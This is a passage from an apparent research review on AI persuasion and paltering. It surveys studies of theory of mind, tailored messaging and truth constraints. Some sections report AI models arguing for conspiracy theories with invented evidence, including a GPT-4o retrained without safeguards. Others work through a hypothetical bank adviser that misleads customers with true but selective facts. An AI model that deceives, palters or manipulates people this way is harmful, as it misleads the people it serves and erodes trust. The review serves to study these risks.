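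An AI system may also know what someone believes but fail to use it to predict what they will do. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. In results added later, GPT-5 correctly answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge, 64.4% of the questions about behaviour and 40.0% of the questions about reasonableness. Random guessing would score 50% on each. The errors suggest that the model lets its own knowledge of the mould affect what it expects of Mary.

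A reminder closes much of this gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted behaviour correctly 67.0% of the time, but 96.9% when the prompt included its own earlier answer about what the character knew. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state raised the score only to 68.9%. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that a reminder also raised the behaviour score of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 28.9% to 63.2%. A bank that wanted its AI adviser to exploit customers' beliefs might therefore do best to have the adviser write down what each customer knows before it replies.

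These scores may understate what current systems can do, because GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and stronger models have since replaced it. But newer models still have room to improve at reading intentions. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, trained a small model to find the hidden saboteurs in Avalon, a game in which some players deceive the rest. The small model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and about as well as Claude Opus 5.5.

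### Beliefs in a conversation

Quizzes usually lay out the relevant events in a short story, whereas a speaker in a conversation has to pick them out from everything else people say. FanToM tests models on conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others discuss, and the model has to work out who knows what. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.5% on it, compared with 87.5% for humans. Claude's score rose to 79.3% when a separate program kept track of who had heard what, so much of the difficulty was in following events. That difficulty should matter less to an adviser talking to only one customer.

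An adviser must also find out what the customer believes and then decide which facts to reveal. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that requires both. A persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals, each of which affects three things, such as the safety of AI, the speed of its development and public trust in it. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of the effects and starts out preferring C. It would choose B if it learned the other four, but A if it learned only a particular two of them.

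Suppose the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C makes AI less safe, and the target switches from C to A. If the persuader also revealed that B speeds up development and increases public trust, the target would choose B. To win, the persuader has to reveal enough to make the target abandon C but not enough to make it choose B.

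In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that treated every statement it received as true and always chose the proposal that best matched its preferences. It answered questions honestly but gave no information unless asked. The table shows how often the persuader won when the researchers told it what the target knew and wanted, and when they didn't.

| Persuader | Had to find out | Was told |
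|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Humans | 29% | 22% |

Random disclosures would win about 10% of the time. When o3 had to find out about the target, it asked fewer questions per game than the human persuaders (4.7 versus 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 versus 2.5). The researchers conclude that o3 could match facts to preferences it could see, but showed no sign of planning how to discover them. They add that o3 may instead have struggled with long plans or with such an uncooperative partner. The players in the pirate game had a similar weakness, because they used the hunter's suspicions only when someone told them what those were.

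The experiment measured persuasion by which proposal the target chose, and did not score the accuracy of the target's beliefs. But the game was designed so that a target that chose A would have rejected A if it had known all the facts. In this respect, the game is closer to paltering than most studies of persuasion are.

The researchers then replaced the program with people, who played the target using assigned preferences. o3 won 51% of games when it had to find out about the target and 66% when it was told, a difference that could be due to chance. Human persuaders won 34% and 35% in the same two conditions. The people playing the target often volunteered what they wanted to know, so o3 hardly needed to ask. Given the same information, they never chose worse for their assigned preferences than the program would have, and in 19% of games they chose better, so being persuaded in this version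 did not necessarily mean being misled.

In a third experiment, the targets used their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. o3 won 43% of 23 games without that information and 94% of 18 games with it. These samples are small, and the difference is not reliable if the excluded games are counted. In the two experiments with people, o3 persuaded many of them while asking very little about what they knew or wanted. An AI system's success at persuasion is therefore poor evidence that it has an accurate model of the listener.

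GPT-5 did better than o3 at anticipating others, although in a different kind of game. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played a version of rock-paper-scissors against programs that ranged from one that did not reason about the player at all to one that anticipated how the player would try to outguess it. GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and outscored the people. Misleading a suspicious listener with true statements takes the same skill, because the speaker has to stay exactly one step ahead. In a second game, where an employee must guess when the employer will inspect, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did worse than people, but caught up when the prompt asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own.

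These games suit a system that learns from feedback, because the players saw their opponent's choice after every round, for 120 rounds in one game and 150 in the other. The adviser gets less feedback from Margaret, who will buy the fund once or not at all and may never tell the adviser what she concluded from the line about quarterly payments.

### Reactions to a message

Predictions about groups can be right even when predictions about individuals are poor. Suppose 60 of the bank's next 100 customers will buy the fund. A model that picks 60 buyers at random gets the total right, but on average it predicts only 52 of the 100 customers correctly. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) makes this point about simulated survey respondents, which can reproduce a population's average answers without reproducing any individual's.

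To predict individuals, researchers build "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's answers to many questions and asking it to answer new ones as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) collects published results. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, twins scored 0.74 when based only on demographic facts such as age and sex, 0.83 when based on interviews, and 0.86 when based on interviews and survey answers. These scores are adjusted because people don't always give the same answer twice, so 1 would mean that the twin predicts people's answers as well as they reproduce their own. In another project, with 2,058 Americans and hundreds of questions for each, twins scored about 0.72 before this adjustment and 0.88 after it.

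Detailed personal information does not always improve predictions. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), digital twins given a person's full set of answers scored 0.748 on new kinds of questions, while twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629. Close answers earn partial credit, so a crude guess can score well. If people's answers were spread evenly between 0 and 1, guessing 0.5 for everyone would score 0.75. By this measure, an adviser that had read everything Margaret wrote to the bank might predict her answers no better than one that knew only a few facts, such as her age.

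Models may predict poorly partly because they fail to pick out the relevant information. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced people's full survey transcripts with a learned summary of which earlier answers matter for which new questions. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, then predicted 62–63% of answers exactly, up from 56–57%.

All of these tests measure how well models predict what a person thinks, but a speaker needs to know how a message will change it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) examined whether models that simulate realistic answers can also estimate the average effect of a message or other intervention. Better prompts made the simulated answers more realistic but did not improve the effect estimates. The models also exaggerated the link between beliefs and actions, which was weak among the real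 participants (a correlation of 0.11). A model with this bias might overestimate how many customers will buy the fund once they believe it is safe.

The most direct test of individual reactions is in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, by Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026). The researchers asked 76 people about one debatable claim and several related beliefs, before and after a conversation with an AI persuader. They then simulated the conversations with artificial listeners that started from the same beliefs, and compared the results with those of real people who had started from similar ones. The simulations had an average error of 0.143 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made them about as accurate as using another real person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction (0.151). The researchers treat this as a pilot because the differences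 are small and the test covers only one claim.

In their other conversations, about half of the people ended up only 4 points closer to the persuader's side on a 100-point scale, and the rest moved 44 points on average. A persuader would benefit from knowing in advance which group a person belongs to.

Some of the artificial listeners also reacted in ways that people would not. When the researchers tried a persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false," ordinary language models playing the listener moved more than they did in response to GPT-5's arguments. In one extreme case, the repeated sentence moved the listener by 89 points, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. Another artificial listener, which broke each message into separate claims and used them to update a network of related beliefs, moved less in response to repetition than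 to real arguments. An adviser that rehearsed on an ordinary language model might therefore learn to repeat itself, which would probably not persuade real customers.

These conversations measured persuasion, and most of the claims were matters of opinion, so they cannot show how well a model predicts whether someone will be misled. It is well established that AI systems can infer people's traits, and current models can usually say what someone believes when a short story makes it clear. Researchers have barely begun to measure how well AI systems predict one person's reaction to one message. Nobody yet knows whether a real AI adviser's guesses about its customers would be accurate enough for tailored messages to work better than generic ones.

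## Does knowing who it is talking to make an AI more persuasive?

A profile of the listener makes an AI system only slightly more persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on the question. Personal information added 0.43 points to an average persuasive effect of 8.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Some smaller experiments found larger gains, but several of those measured how persuasive people thought a message was, or compared the personalized message with one written for somebody else.

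In these experiments, researchers usually collect a profile of each person in a survey and give it to the AI, so it rarely has to guess what someone is like. Almost all of the experiments measure how much opinions or behaviour changed. They can suggest whether the bank's adviser would sell more funds if it had Margaret's file, but not whether she would end up with a less accurate idea of what she had bought.

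### Targeting before language models

Microtargeting means sending different messages to narrow groups or individuals based on their profiles. Matz and colleagues (2017) tailored advertisements to people's personality traits, and *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that they observed substantial changes in behaviour. Public concern grew after widely publicized claims that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had microtargeted voters in Britain's 2016 referendum on the European Union and in that year's American presidential election.

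Even if a matched advertisement works, one strong advertisement might have worked as well on everyone. Tappin and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches for political messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) explain in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that Tappin's team tested messages on people in advance, then used machine learning to choose the ones that worked better on particular demographic groups. Targeting had an advantage mainly on one of the two policy issues the team studied.

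### Written messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no sign that giving GPT-4 a reader's personal details made its messages more persuasive. They built a web application that inserted people's demographic and political details into GPT-4's instructions, and tested it on 8,587 people and four political issues. Messages written with these details raised support for the AI's position by 4.83 points, and messages written without them raised it by 6.20, a difference that could be due to chance. Changing which details GPT-4 received, or how many, did not alter the pattern.

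Matz and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. According to Meguellati and colleagues, ChatGPT's messages did better in four of their studies when they matched people's psychological profiles. But Hackenburg and Margetts measured support for a policy, whereas much of the evidence from Matz and colleagues concerns how effective people thought the messages were. An extravert might prefer a lively advertisement to a quiet one without liking the product any more.

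The comparison message also differed. In several of their tests, Matz and colleagues asked participants to choose between an advertisement written for their own personality and one written for the opposite personality. If participants prefer the matched advertisement, either the match attracted them or the mismatch put them off. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparison with a generic message.

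Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed each participant six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three contained a generic post, a post written for the participant's own combination of age, gender, politics and religiosity, and a post written for a contrasting combination. For example, an older, religious, right-wing man's contrasting post would be aimed at young, secular, left-wing women. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

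In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts written for the right profile raised no more money than generic ones, and posts written for the wrong profile raised less. The second experiment, with 642 people, gave different results:

| Outcome in the second experiment | Generic | Right profile | Wrong profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus donated per post (AI and human posts together) | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
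| Rated persuasiveness of the AI's posts (1 to 7) | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |

Whether a charity should tailor its posts depends on whether it looks at donations or ratings. The right profile raised donations by 2.6 percentage points and the wrong one barely reduced them, so on that measure the charity should tailor its posts even if its records are unreliable. The right profile did not improve the ratings and the wrong one lowered them by 0.39 points, so on that measure the charity should send everyone the generic post. The charity wants the money, so donations are the better guide, but the sums were tiny and the first experiment found no such gain. Because all six charities shared one bonus, the donation figures show which posts people preferred, not how much they would have given after seeing a single post.

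The wrong profile lowered the ratings of the AI's posts but made no clear difference to the ratings of posts by human writers. GPT-4.5 may have followed the tailoring instruction more closely than the human writers did, which would make a mismatch easier to notice.

Ratings of single messages may also miss effects that build up. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) describes an experiment with AI-written messages that encouraged people to be more physically active. Adding personality information to the AI's instructions made no difference to how people rated individual messages, but their overall impressions varied with how many personality-matched messages they had received. These findings are about people's opinions of the messages, not whether they exercised more.

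The kind of information in the profile probably matters too. Age, party and personality give a writer little idea of which arguments a person hasn't heard or which worry is holding them back. Knowing that Daniel hates fees is much more useful to the bank than knowing that he is 33.

### Debates and conversations

The most famous result in favour of profiles comes from Salvi and colleagues (2025), who had people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. They gave some of the debaters basic demographic facts about their opponents. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than human debaters without them about 64% of the time. This was the only significant difference, and GPT-4 without the facts did not reliably beat the human debaters.

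This result alone doesn't show that profiles make AI more persuasive, though people often cite it as proof. The winning side was an AI with a profile, while the losing side was a human without one. GPT-4's weaker result without a profile suggests that the profile helped, but each comparison with human debaters involved only about 300 people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The study measured persuasion as agreement with the debater's side.

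Other comparisons between AI and human persuaders are even weaker evidence about the effect of profiles. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 such comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between AI and people. The AI had a profile in only one of the 12, from Salvi and colleagues. In Meguellati and colleagues' experiment, 400 people compared advertisements by an AI with advertisements by human experts and split almost evenly (51.1% to 48.9%). The AI and the experts had both tailored their advertisements to the same personality traits, so the experiment did not measure what tailoring added.

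Argyle and colleagues compared generic messages, personalized messages and conversations. GPT-4 argued against participants' existing views on immigration (1,862 people) or on the place of teachers' political views in schools (1,819 people). One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to their traits and beliefs. A third had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case. GPT-4 gave a fourth group a motivational interview, a counselling technique that encourages people to find their own reasons to change.

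Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message and the argumentative conversation did about as well as the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points between the groups, so they would have missed a gain as small as the 0.43 points in *Science*. The two results are therefore compatible.

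The researchers also compared GPT-4's tailored messages with its generic ones. The wording differed, but one-sentence summaries of the main arguments overlapped strongly, so the profile changed how GPT-4 presented its case more than which case it made. The bank's adviser benefits from knowing its customers because it can choose different facts for Margaret and Daniel. An experiment in which the AI makes much the same argument to everybody barely tests that benefit.

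### The largest test

Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, and recorded 76,977 participations. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

They tried three ways of using personal information:

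- **Instructions.** The AI received the person's initial rating and a written explanation of why they held that view.
- **Training on examples.** The researchers trained models on successful persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's rating, explanation and nine other details, such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
- **Choosing between replies.** A second model, called a reward model, predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the system sent the one with the highest score. In half of the cases, the reward model could also see the personal information.

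The average gain across all three was 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. This result is more informative than the earlier ones because the written explanations gave the AI the person's belief and their reasons for it, which are much closer to what a palterer would want to know than age or party.

Several other changes had larger effects:

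| Change | Points added to the persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Giving the AI personal information | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Letting a reward model choose the replies of openly available models | 2.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.5 |

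The researchers take the small gain from personal information as evidence that people respond to political messages in broadly similar ways. If so, even a perfect model of the listener would make an AI only slightly more persuasive.

The reward model complicates this interpretation because it was a kind of listener model, predicting how a person's opinion would change given the conversation so far. It made openly available models considerably more persuasive, but added only about 0.6 points to commercial ones. Predicting reactions may therefore help where profiles do not. But the replies it chose for the open models also contained about one more checkable claim per conversation, so the reward model may have learned what persuades people in general.

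Paying close attention to the listener did not help much either. The researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies, including deep canvassing, which draws out people's views at length before arguing, and moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. Both persuaded people less than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective strategy was to provide plenty of facts and evidence, which raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

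### Facts in place of profiles

The number of checkable claims in a conversation was one of the best predictors of how much opinions shifted. Across the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides an even more direct test. It compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The humans included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

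The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but this barely improved their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

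The slower AI had as many turns as before to respond to what people told it, but it lost its advantage because it could say less. Human persuaders who relied on stories, their partner's values or careful listening also did no better than those who relied on information.

In a separate experiment, an AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence for each £1 that people could give, while human canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

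It is not clear why extra claims help. Each claim might add a little to the case, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The researchers raise a third possibility, that the more claims someone hears, the more likely they are to hear the one that works on them. If so, an AI that can make 37 claims may not need to know which one will work on a particular listener.

In the bank example, the adviser had room for one fact. It misled 50% of customers with a generic message and 65% by choosing the right fact for each type. If it can mention both facts, and each works independently of the other, it misleads 72% of type A and 82% of type B, or 77% overall. That is more than it misled by tailoring a single fact, and it requires no profile. The 77% may be an overestimate, because a weak fact can make people doubt a strong one.

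By this reasoning, knowing the listener should matter more when a speaker has little room, as in a short advertisement, or when saying too much is risky. It was risky in the policy game of Moore, Cooper and colleagues, where o3 did far better against a simple program when the researchers told it what the program knew and wanted. In political persuasion experiments, an AI seldom loses anything by making an extra argument.

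Which facts an AI uses may also matter more than how many it uses. In *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand investigated why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and what had convinced them, and the AI then argued against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered average belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points, so removing the facts removed about two thirds of the effect.

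Telling the AI to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims by about a third, from 26 to 18 per conversation. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, with no sign that the shorter replies were less persuasive. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may need the right evidence against their belief, not just more of it. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, so it could have missed a moderate drop in persuasiveness.

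The AI knew each participant's own reasons in every version of the treatment. Nobody received a standard rebuttal written for all believers in the same theory, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from fitting the evidence to the person. Participants whose belief fell often said that facts and logic addressing their own claims had convinced them. People don't always know what changed their minds, but these answers suggest that an AI might become more persuasive by hearing someone's reasons than by knowing their age or party.

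### Is a conversation already personalized?

One objection to these results is that a chatbot without a profile still learns about people from what they type, as Daniel's adviser learned about his flat. If people reveal the most useful facts about themselves anyway, a profile will add little, even if the chatbot relies heavily on those facts.

This objection applies to the conversations in *Science*, but it does not explain the results for written messages. Someone reading a single message cannot reveal anything about themselves to the AI, so a profile should be especially useful. But Hackenburg and Margetts detected no benefit, nor did Argyle and colleagues when they compared their two written messages.

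Comparing conversations with fixed messages gives a rough idea of how much more persuasive an AI becomes by responding to people. In a study in *Science*, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added 2.9 points. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6, so conversation added about a third of the total effect for both models. We can't credit all of that third to a better understanding of the listener, because a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more claims.

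The other comparisons suggest a similar or smaller benefit. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, short conversations were not detectably more persuasive than a generic message. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, with 903 people, belief in conspiracy theories fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single message and 1.4 after a conversation about something else. After adjusting for the 1.4-point fall and for differences in starting beliefs, the researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect. But that message answered reasons the participant had already written down, so an AI may not need much back-and-forth if it knows from the start why someone holds a belief.

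The objection is therefore partly right. The small gain from profiles does not show that listener models are useless, and responding to people in conversation could increase persuasion several times as much. Still, in the *Science* study, a fixed message that could not respond to the reader produced most of the persuasive effect.

One small experiment gave an AI information that listeners would not normally tell it. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The participants did not know about this until halfway through.

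During the hidden phase, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it received the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across both phases, people shifted toward the chatbot's position in 53% of the conversations with signals and 26% of those without. These differences are large but come from very few people. The chatbot also asked questions less often with the signals and instructions, when 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. Making more assertions and asking fewer questions might make a chatbot more persuasive even if it can't read people's reactions.

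The chatbot could write only two sentences at a time, so it could not rely on making many claims. If knowing the listener helps most when a speaker has little room, a benefit should appear in this kind of conversation. An experiment that sent the chatbot another person's heart rate would help show whether the signals themselves mattered.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science* that the settings that made AI most persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. They used an AI fact-checker to rate 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professionals. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In one experiment, the same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's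 accuracy from 70% to 56%.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, strategy, training and use of personal information. Such a system would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average system they tested. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate, up from 16%.

False claims do not seem to make these systems persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use invented information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The more persuasive settings may be less accurate because they call for more claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which worked on the study, suggests that models eventually run out of reliable facts and turn to weaker material.

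Listeners are poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. In the contest with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

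All of these figures measure how accurate the AI's statements were, not how accurate people's beliefs became. Most of the experiments were about political opinions, such as whether a policy is a good idea, which have no agreed right answer to score a listener against. The conspiracy experiments come closest to measuring the accuracy of beliefs, because evidence clearly contradicts many popular conspiracy theories, so people who believe them less are usually nearer the truth. But the researchers did not check whether each participant's theory was false, and some conspiracies are real.

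A fact-checker who rated the bank adviser's conversation with Margaret in this way would give it full marks, because everything the adviser told her was true. The models in the *Science* experiments were free to make inaccurate claims when they ran short of good ones, so those experiments cannot show how much a profile would help an AI that could use only true statements.

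## Can an AI that is told to use only true facts still mislead people?

An AI told to use only true facts can still mislead people, but much less than one that is free to lie. In the most direct test so far, this instruction cut the rise in belief in conspiracy theories by more than 60%. Belief still rose by about 4.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and some of that rise probably came from true statements that gave a false impression.

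### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants described the theory, explained why they half believed it, and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Each then chatted for about five minutes with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

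The researchers ran this experiment three times, with 2,724 people in all. The first time, they used a version of GPT-4o that they had retrained to remove its safeguards, and the second time, they used the standard model. They allowed both versions to invent evidence. The third time, they told the standard model to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade.

| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
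|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Truth constraint | +4.55 | −10.98 | 5.9% |

The standard safeguards made little difference. The standard model argued for the theory in 97% of conversations when told to. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supported the claim with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

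These experiments measured whether the AI misled people as well as whether it persuaded them. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 91% of the participants' theories as false and only 2% as true, so participants who came to believe their theory more strongly nearly always became less accurate.

The truth constraint did not reliably make the model less persuasive when it argued against a theory. This fits a result from the *Just the Facts* experiments on committed believers, where Costello and colleagues also tried an AI that supplied relevant facts and counterarguments without being told to persuade anyone. Belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as with the standard instructions. An AI can use many true facts to argue against a false theory, so a ban on lying limits it little.

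The comparison between the constrained and unconstrained models is weaker evidence than a single randomized experiment would be, because the researchers recruited the three samples separately. People in the constrained experiment were about 11 years younger on average, and the researchers did not register the third experiment in advance. But age did not predict how easily the AI swayed people, and the drop from 11.9 to 4.55 points is too large to attribute to chance.

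### Where the reduction came from

The constrained model did not try to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that the model often started presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

In the rest, the model argued for the theory, but with only 64% of the standard model's effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model switched sides, but their averages suggest a more even split. Belief rose by 4.55 points overall, so it must have risen by about 7.8 points where the model argued for the theory as instructed. Failing to argue for the theory therefore accounts for about 3.3 points of the reduction, and weaker persuasion for about 4.1.

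The bank's adviser would have less reason to switch sides than the model in this experiment. There is little accurate evidence for mind control by aircraft, but a model can find true things to say in favour of a fund, such as its good returns, regular payments and 140 securities. A truth constraint on a sales adviser might therefore leave closer to 64% of the effect than the 38% it left in this experiment overall. Even 64% could be too high or too low for the bank, because the model probably kept arguing mostly for theories that had some real evidence behind them.

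Models also differ in how readily they argue for a false theory. In a fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. The researchers allowed all four to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when they told each model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it did so | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
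| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 behaved as though it had a truth constraint, although the prompt didn't include one. It argued against the theory in most conversations, and people believed the theory less afterward. Newer models have since replaced all four models, and their developers may have made different choices.

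People were more cautious about what they would say in public. Before and after the conversation, the same participants wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by only about 9 points, even though private belief rose by more than 20.

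### Was the rest paltering?

Costello and colleagues think the constrained model was paltering. It could no longer invent evidence, but it could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims together in a way that implied something false. For example, someone who wants you to doubt the Moon landings can truthfully say that the flag ripples in the footage, without mentioning that the astronauts were twisting the pole.

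The main evidence for this is that belief rose even when the model's claims were highly accurate. In the most accurate quarter of the constrained conversations, belief rose by 5.12 points, slightly more than the average for that experiment. In the most accurate quarter of the standard model's conversations, it rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as that model's average. The results for the three newer models that promoted the theories also support this, because Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most.

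However, the researchers ran the accuracy analysis after they had seen the data. The model's claims were probably most accurate when a theory had some real evidence in its favour, which would also make the theory easier to argue for. Many of the constrained conversations would also have included at least one false claim, since each contained about 12 checkable claims and 5.9% of claims were false. Paltering is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly, because nobody recorded what participants inferred from any particular true statement. Some participants may instead have deferred to an AI that seemed to take their theory seriously.

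The accuracy of individual claims does not fully explain why the constraint worked. Highly accurate conversations raised belief by 11.5 points without the constraint but by only 5.12 points with it. Perhaps a model told to be truthful also adds qualifications and context, so it misleads less with true statements as well as lying less. In that case, the bank's adviser would do more harm if it stated only true facts but left out the qualifications and context.

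Paltering would also be harder to correct. In the first two experiments, participants whose AI had argued for the theory then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the false claims one by one. They ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. When every claim is true, there are no false claims to rebut, so a correction has to supply the missing context.

### When lying is allowed

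AI systems seem to rarely rely on paltering, or misleading with true statements, when they can lie. The evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, which describes four experiments using questions that have a right answer. One question was whether sinks drain in opposite directions in the northern and southern hemispheres, which they generally do not. Participants answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, who tried to talk them into an assigned answer. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. The AI's instructions allowed it to lie.

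When the AI argued for a wrong answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations and misleading ones in 68%. For example, it might mislead someone about the sinks by mentioning the Coriolis effect, a real result of the Earth's rotation, without saying that the effect is far too weak to matter in a sink. Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones.

This figure probably understates how often the advisers' supporting evidence was true but misleading. The labelling scheme allowed an adviser to be marked as making a false statement just for repeating its assigned wrong answer, so one that supported that answer entirely with true facts could still be labelled as lying. Also, roughly half of the conversations were about persuading someone of the right answer, where an adviser has little reason to mislead.

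The researchers also had trouble agreeing on what was misleading. When two of them labelled the same 140 conversations, their agreement on misleading statements was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on every other category was between 0.48 and 0.86, including 0.76 for false statements. An AI system labelled the full set, and it agreed with the researchers about as much as they agreed with each other. Any count of misleading statements, including the 1.4%, is therefore uncertain.

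Misleading statements may still have helped the AI persuade people. When it disagreed with someone, its odds of persuading them were about 1.5 times as high in conversations that contained misleading statements, even after the researchers accounted for other tactics, such as flattery and false statements. The link disappeared when they looked only at the AI's opening message, so it may partly reflect how the AI responded to people who were already changing their minds.

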